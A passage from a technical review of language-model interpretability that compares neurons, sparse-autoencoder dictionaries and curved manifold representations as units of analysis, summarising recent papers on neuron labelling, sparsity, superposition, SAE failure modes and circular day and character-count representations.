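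In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly avoid the problem by looking at circuits. For each strong activation of a neuron, they trace which earlier components caused it and which later ones used it, then group activations with similar causes and uses into "modes". They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

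They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model guessed the neuron's activations token by token from the description, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. After the researchers had removed the neuron, putting these guesses in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
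- Agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most informative because it requires the description to give the right size of activation at each token and the rest of the network to respond as it normally would. The 95% is less impressive because random text rarely mentions Colorado or anything like it, so even a vague description such as "places in the United States" could do well. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a harder test. All three tests are also more informative about strong activations than about weak ones.

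The choice of text also limits the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety research needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The paper proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. Auditors most need labels to be accurate on inputs like jailbreaks, where a label that works on ordinary web text may fail.

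Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approach labelling by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than at what activates it. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An existing automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John.

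Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with a technique called the J-lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which answers the concern that each layer uses its own code.

The 1% figure describes neurons' effects on the output, so it does not conflict with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. "Adds John" is a good label for predicting what a neuron does to the output, but the same neuron is a poor sign that the model is thinking about password cracking, because Bible stories activate it too. The figure also depends on the J-lens, because the count leaves out any second concept that the technique cannot read.

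There is fairly good evidence that most neurons in current language models have a useful short description. It comes from two groups using different methods on different models, although one of the groups is Goodfire. The 90% figure is much less well supported. The group that posts as inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of that claim, which may provide an outside test.

### How many neurons does a model need?

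Good labels for neurons would be less useful if every prediction depended on a million of them. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons are needed by keeping only the strongest activations in each layer on each token and setting the rest to zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP layers consist of many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%.

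Goodfire tested only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that the model's layers also contain a shared expert, which processes every token and which the test left untouched. Goodfire's rule kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. When the shared expert's neurons are counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

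inneratom-ai went on to test 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one the group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Over the same range, however, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The other families of dense models (those without separate experts) show the same pattern less strongly.

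| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both trends are real, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that larger models divide their work more finely. For someone who wants to check everything that went into a prediction, the number matters, and its increase makes checking harder. Some of this increase could be because larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount for them and a stricter test.

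The replication also examined neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models. Their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to their expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups. The result may not hold for Goodfire's model, where inneratom-ai has not run this check, because that model's router depends much less on which token it is handling.

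A particular behaviour can need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, for example "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The research organisation Transluce first released this work in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence on the choice, kept the most influential ones, and set all the others to their average activations. They scored the resulting circuit C by

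faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right form over the wrong one, M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole preference. About 200 neurons came close to that, and averaging out those neurons alone removed nearly all of the preference.

Neurons looked worse than dictionary entries in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output after the final weight matrix, where each coordinate mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This is direct evidence that the architecture's special axes matter in practice. A better method of estimating influence then closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

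The counts of 200 neurons for this circuit and 286,000 for the largest Gemma model measure different things. The sentences in the verb test follow fixed templates, so the average activations already contain most of what the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. In the other test, the neurons have to support the entire prediction on ordinary text.

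Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these by hand because the descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron up or down changed the top answer from the capital to the state. No change to the "state" group altered the top answer, so the interventions support only the other five labels. Most of the circuit remains unexplained because they chose only 23 of the 257 neurons.

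Facts also seem to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If so, an auditor could read parts of the answer but could not expect to find all of it in one place.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, *Media Monitor* reports. His figure is far below Cammarata's 90% partly because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name, while Hilton's estimate is about how the whole model works. Labelling the parts well does not explain how they combine. Even for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections between neurons to get above 80% faithfulness, and they concede that a reasonably complete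 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. The November papers, which appeared after he spoke, partly answer the first criticism, but the connection counts suggest that the second still applies.

### Is superposition absent?

Cammarata's case against superposition is strongest for InceptionV1, where he could retrain the network and re-examine the original example. It is weaker for language models, because clean labels do not rule out superposition. A layer might have a hundred neurons for dogs, each of which also responds faintly to cars. A researcher who labels neurons by their strongest activations would correctly label them all "dog". A later layer could still add up the hundred faint responses to detect cars reliably,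 and the single-neuron labels would not show this. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

The pruning experiments partly test this possibility. If models stored much information in faint activations, removing those activations should do serious harm, and in Goodfire's model the average harm was small. But an average over ordinary text can hide the loss of rarely needed information, and the dense Gemma models had to keep between a fifth and two fifths of their neurons. Features could also be spread over strongly active neurons, which pruning would leave in place.

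Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Two of her reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. This is her current belief, based partly on work with toy models, and it still needs testing in large models.

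The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own vector w to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions. That many vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. A later neuron that reads the stream along its gate weights g will therefore pick up a little from many earlier neurons. Finding single-function neurons would not remove the need to understand directions in the stream.

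## Directions and sparse dictionaries as units

The residual stream has no special axes, so its units have to be directions, and under superposition those directions are not all orthogonal. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions from saved activations. Trusting this dictionary means assuming that the model stores features as directions and that training an SAE finds them.

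### How superposition works

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store more features than they have dimensions. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A matrix W compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and the network rebuilds the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each of these directions. The bias b shifts the readings up or down, and ReLU then replaces the negative ones with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

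L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i. The experimenters also choose the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1.

For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −½, so a feature with value 1 adds −½ to the readings of the other two. With b = 0, the network behaves as follows:

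| Feature values | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, ½, 0 | ¾, 0, −¾ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the errors and the output is perfect. When two are equally active, the network outputs half the true value of each. If one is half as strong as the other, the network outputs zero for the weaker one. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is the same as for an empty input.

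The code therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half the inputs, 57% do.

In the two rows with exactly two active features, h still contains the information. A decoder that assumed at most two active features could solve for both values, so those errors come from reading each direction separately. Most SAEs read directions in a similarly simple way.

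Without the ReLU, superposition would never pay. Elhage and colleagues show that training a purely linear version amounts roughly to minimising

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In the linear case, the best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. ReLU makes negative overlap harmless when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps.

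In experiments with five features of varying importance in two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features that tended to occur together were placed at right angles where there was room, and features that never occurred together were placed opposite each other.

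*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from full representation, in which it stores them all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that evenly spread arrangements like the triangle can appear when all features are equally frequent, but that only the more frequent features spread out this way when frequencies differ.

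These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but not that any particular language model uses it, because the researchers chose the features, their sparsity and the task. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and Cammarata now disputes the vision-model example that first suggested the idea. Dictionary learning can produce readable entries even where there is no superposition, so finding such entries does not prove that a model uses it.

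### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, converts it into a long list z that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. There are usually many times more latents than dimensions. The original training objective is

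L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of all the latents' activations, which encourages using few latents, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could shrink every activation and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser.

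The penalty also makes latent activations too small. Suppose x has strength 2 along a single latent's direction, and let z be that latent's activation. Training then minimises (2 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 1.8 instead of 2.

Several variants avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so complicated inputs can have more active latents than simple ones. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves activations above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs, which address a different problem, require the first few hundred latents, say, to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.

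Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of the SAE with different training targets. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe what the MLP does rather than what a vector contains. A crosscoder takes activations from several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared set of latents, so a feature that persists through ten layers can have one latent instead of ten.

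### How dictionaries became the default

In 2023 Anthropic and a separate research group trained SAEs on small language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) mentions latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology among the results. The latents also seemed to mix fewer unrelated things than neurons did. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained dictionaries on GPT-4. Public collections of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B then let other researchers use them without training their own.

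The method needed no labels and found concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers could change a model's behaviour by turning some latents up or down. This was good evidence that many latents were interpretable and that some affected behaviour, but it did not show that a dictionary listed the model's own features. The comparison with neurons weakened later, when Arora and colleagues measured neurons by their own activations. By then, other researchers were questioning how much dictionaries helped with practical tasks.

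### Four known faults

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower latents in place of one latent from a smaller dictionary. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent includes part of its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead.

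In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a case where the two faults occur together. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. For each beginning, the table gives the share of items with that beginning on which a latent was active.

| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
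|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | begins with "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | begins with "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | begins with "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | begins with "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | begins with "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Someone who relied on the general latent in the larger dictionary would miss most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as".

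The training objective rewards absorption. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'". Whenever c is present, so is p, and the activation is p + c. Two separate latents reconstruct this vector with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along p + c reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both features are directions in this example, but the objective still favors merging them, so absorption is a fault of the method and not evidence against the hypothesis that features are directions.

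Splitting is harder to judge because it can be an improvement. In one of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to both mathematical transformations and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for them. But splitting that never stopped would count against the strong hypothesis. In the "a" example, the general latent recovered in still larger dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest ones. In this case, at least, the splitting came from too tight a limit on active latents.

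Dead latents are dictionary entries that are never or almost never active. They can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no signal for correcting it. In *SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial activations built from known directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at recovering the directions when few latents were allowed to be active, apparently because many latents had died. All the features in that data were directions, so the failure again came from training.

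The last fault is the error that remains after reconstruction, x − x̂. It may contain rare features that the dictionary has no entry for, or structure that no set of directions describes well. Researchers cannot distinguish these by the size of the error. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on activations they had generated entirely from linear features, and all four left about 29% of the variance unexplained. A large error in reconstructing a language model's activations is therefore compatible with the linear hypothesis. To use the error as evidence against the hypothesis, a researcher would have to find a property in it and show that no single direction captures that property.

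### How researchers score a dictionary

Three numbers appear in most papers. The first, called L0, is the average number of active latents per token. The second is the reconstruction error, often given as the share of variance explained. The third, loss recovered, measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

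Here L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero.

Zeroing all the activations at one point in the residual stream breaks the model, so the denominator is very large and almost any reconstruction scores well. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.3, and zeroing raises it to 12. The SAE has recovered 9.7 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 97%.

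The same result looks much worse when measured in training compute. Suppose that loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 as compute C grows, and that the gap above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15. The intact model's loss is 0.3 above the floor and the altered model's is 0.6 above it. Compute would have to fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, to double the gap in this way. The altered model, despite its score of 97%, would therefore be only as good as one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The same rise of 0.3 would matter far less in a poor model with a loss of 4.5, so percentages from different models are not comparable.

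These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. When reconstructions from OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Such a dictionary may still be good enough for a narrow purpose, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the latents account for nearly everything the model computes.

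Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this method can lead them to reject a perfect dictionary. They built artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active at a time, but allowed only five active latents. The dictionary of true features had an error of 4.88, while an SAE trained under the same limit reached 2.73 by learning the wrong directions.

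With a limit of five features out of eleven, the true dictionary has to leave out the other six. A latent can cover some of what is missing by mixing in a little of the features that usually accompany its own. It also picks up negative amounts of features that rarely accompany its own, so a "French poetry" latent might include a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature. Training recovered the features exactly when the limit matched the true number. When the limit was too high, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

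Choosing the number of active latents therefore partly means making an assumption about the data. In this toy model, the average overlap between latents was smallest at the true number, so minimizing overlap may be a way to choose the number when the true one is unknown. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the same measure pointed to the L0 (number of active latents) at which latents worked best as simple detectors. The authors conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents.

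### When a dictionary can recover real features

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary. They prove that this dictionary is essentially unique if its directions are distinct enough and the data combine them in enough different ways. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations exactly with fewer directions at a time, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

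Real SAEs have far fewer latents than there may be features, and they reconstruct imperfectly. For that case Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with m latents finds feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, it covers a number of features on the order of √m, or about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072. In simulations the SAEs recovered many more.

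Older results have stricter conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a wide enough SAE fully recovers the features if two features are almost never active at once and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The triangle meets the second condition, but a dictionary with more than 2m directions in m dimensions cannot.

Even the right dictionary may not be enough, because it can allow several ways to build the same vector, as in the two-unit example. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and yet activate different latents on the same inputs. For the activations to be nearly unique, they require accurate reconstruction, dense sampling of the data and varied combinations of latents. They also require latents that occur together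 to be distinct enough to satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, where D is the dictionary. In other words, adding up the directions must roughly preserve the length of the code z. The triangle fails this test when all three features are active, since z = (1, 1, 1) has a squared length of 3 and the sum of the directions has length 0.

Tests on artificial data show how far current SAEs are from the ideal. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other three kinds of SAE recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features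 were among the most frequent, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' theorem and is a problem for anyone using a dictionary to look for rare behaviour.

SynthSAEBench is less crowded, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average, but it adds correlations and hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. The researchers scored latents as detectors with F1, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available. The SAEs with the best reconstruction, which pick their latents one at a time, were poor at finding the true features. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at finding the features. Researchers need artificial data of this kind to check a benchmark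 score against the truth, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does for several common benchmarks.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from SynthSAEBench that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the linear hypothesis. The first claim is well supported for their data. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, but they argue that SAEs for language models are also too small. The second claim goes too far. The benchmark cannot show that the linear hypothesis is true of language models, because its own features are directions by construction. It does show that SAEs would do poorly even if all features were directions, so their failures on language models are only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

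The best evidence from real networks comes from Peng and colleagues' tests on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, which counts against the view that directions only split into finer pieces as dictionaries grow. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. However, other studies find large differences between SAEs that start from different random weights. The definition of a match was also fairly loose, since it required a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Embedding models produce one vector per text, so the result may not carry over to the residual stream of a language model.

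All of this work assumes that one list of directions, added together, describes the activation for every later part of the network. The claim that features are directions does not imply this. In the two-unit example, one later neuron might respond to the first axis and another to (1, −1), so both directions would matter to the model. The activation (4, 2) can be written as 4 and 2 along the axes or as 3 and 1 along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), but adding all four contributions gives (8, 4). A dictionary can therefore include all four directions, but it cannot give each one its full value and still rebuild the vector. Finding which directions the later neurons respond to would require looking at their weights as well as the activations.

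## Curved representations and pieces of the weights as units

Single directions fit some findings badly, and researchers have proposed two replacements. One still describes activations but allows units with several dimensions, such as circles and curves. The other starts from the weights instead and splits them into pieces.

### When a feature needs more than one dimension

A property that takes two numbers to describe may still be just a pair of one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

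- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and one of the cases needs fewer dimensions. An example is a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. For any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. The points are also not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

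Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. They grouped SAE latents that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored each reconstruction. In GPT-2 they found days, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles, and in Mistral 7B they found days and months. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

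### Adding three days by rotation

Put day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), with Monday as day 0. Adding three days turns the point (x, y) through three sevenths of a circle:

x′ = x cos(6π/7) − y sin(6π/7)

y′ = x sin(6π/7) + y cos(6π/7)

Saturday is day 5, at (−0.22, −0.97). Adding three days with the formulas moves it to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. On a straight line, 5 + 3 would give 8, and the network would need another step, unnecessary on the circle, to subtract 7.

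For a fixed number of days, this rotation is a linear operation that a single weight matrix can perform. If the number comes from the question, the cosine and sine in the formulas depend on the question too, so the network has to multiply one input by another. This multiplication requires a nonlinear component, such as a gated neuron.

A dictionary trained on these seven points could reconstruct them perfectly in at least two ways. It could use the plane's two axes, which takes four latents (right, left, up and down) because SAE activations cannot be negative. It could also use seven latents, each pointing at one day. The standard training objective penalises the sum of the activations, which averages 1.27 per day with the four latents but is only 1 with the seven, so training favours the seven day detectors. Their labels would all be correct, but would not show that the days form a cycle.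 Only the angles between the latents' directions contain that information.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how dictionaries represent such shapes, called manifolds. In capture, the ideal case, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the shape and spans the space it occupies. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, as in the seven-day list. In dilution, many latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the shape.

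They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Among the latents for years, some were active every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Someone who read these latents one at a time would have trouble recognising a timeline. Grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, failed to reassemble the shapes. Grouping them by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other worked better, though the comparison covered only three shapes with three latents each.

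### Does the model compute with the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested models that have the circles on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. GPT-2 got 8 day questions and 10 month questions right although it has the circles too, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

To intervene, they fitted a probe that located the circle in the activations at the day's token. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The later layers of Mistral 7B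 and Llama 3 8B evidently read the day from this plane.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with 14 or, oddly, 114. Before the conversion, the model also represented sums of 9 and 21 differently, which a calendar circle could not do because both mean September and fall on the same point.

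This account still involves circles, but they represent numbers. One has a period of 10, so it encodes the last digit of the sum, and others have periods such as 2, 5 and 20. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 writes to these circles, and setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Many of the 28 read one number with their gate weights and the other with their up weights, which provides the multiplication that rotation requires.

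The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed which day the model took as its input, and a model that converts days to numbers would also respond to that change. Their intervention shows that later layers use the circle, but not what operation those layers perform on it.

Even the ring may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the weekday ring in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The output changed more smoothly when they intervened at a late layer, where few layers remain to sharpen a difference.

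Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the positions between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a move of the same size outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it.

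Days are a discrete concept, so these results may not extend to continuous ones such as colour or temperature. But they weaken the best-known example of an irreducible feature. If a model uses only seven points, a line through two neighbours contains two sevenths of the data, which brings the feature closer to a mixture.

### How a model counts characters

Line breaking gives stronger evidence for a curve. In text wrapped to a fixed width, a model has to predict when the next word will not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The input does not state the width or the number of characters so far in the current line.

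When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A linear probe for the count still explained 98.5% of its variance, so a high probe score does not by itself show that the model stores the count along one direction. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, in only those six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

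Attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the line width. A simplified version on a circle shows why curvature helps. Put the count c and the width w on a circle with N positions, where N is larger than any width. If a head rotates the count forward by ε positions, its attention score is

cos(2π(w − c − ε)/N)

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. If each number lay along a single direction, the score would be proportional to c × w, which keeps growing and so has no peak at the end of the line.

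Haiku's heads do the equivalent on the real curves. A head twists the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it attends to the previous line break as the line nears its limit. One such head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others with different offsets distinguished the two cases. The model then places the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" classified real cases well, scoring 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

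Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the line break, while most of 180 other two-character insertions had only moderate effects. This is good evidence for the account because the heads' behaviour on code suggested in advance what would disrupt line breaking in prose.

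Ten latents in Anthropic's dictionary cover the count curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from 45 to 65, and so on in widening ranges. Usually two are active at once, and together they rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers needed these latents because their first attempts, with probes and patching, had looked for the wrong quantities and made little progress. But the latents split one operation, twisting a curve, into many interactions between pairs, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax.

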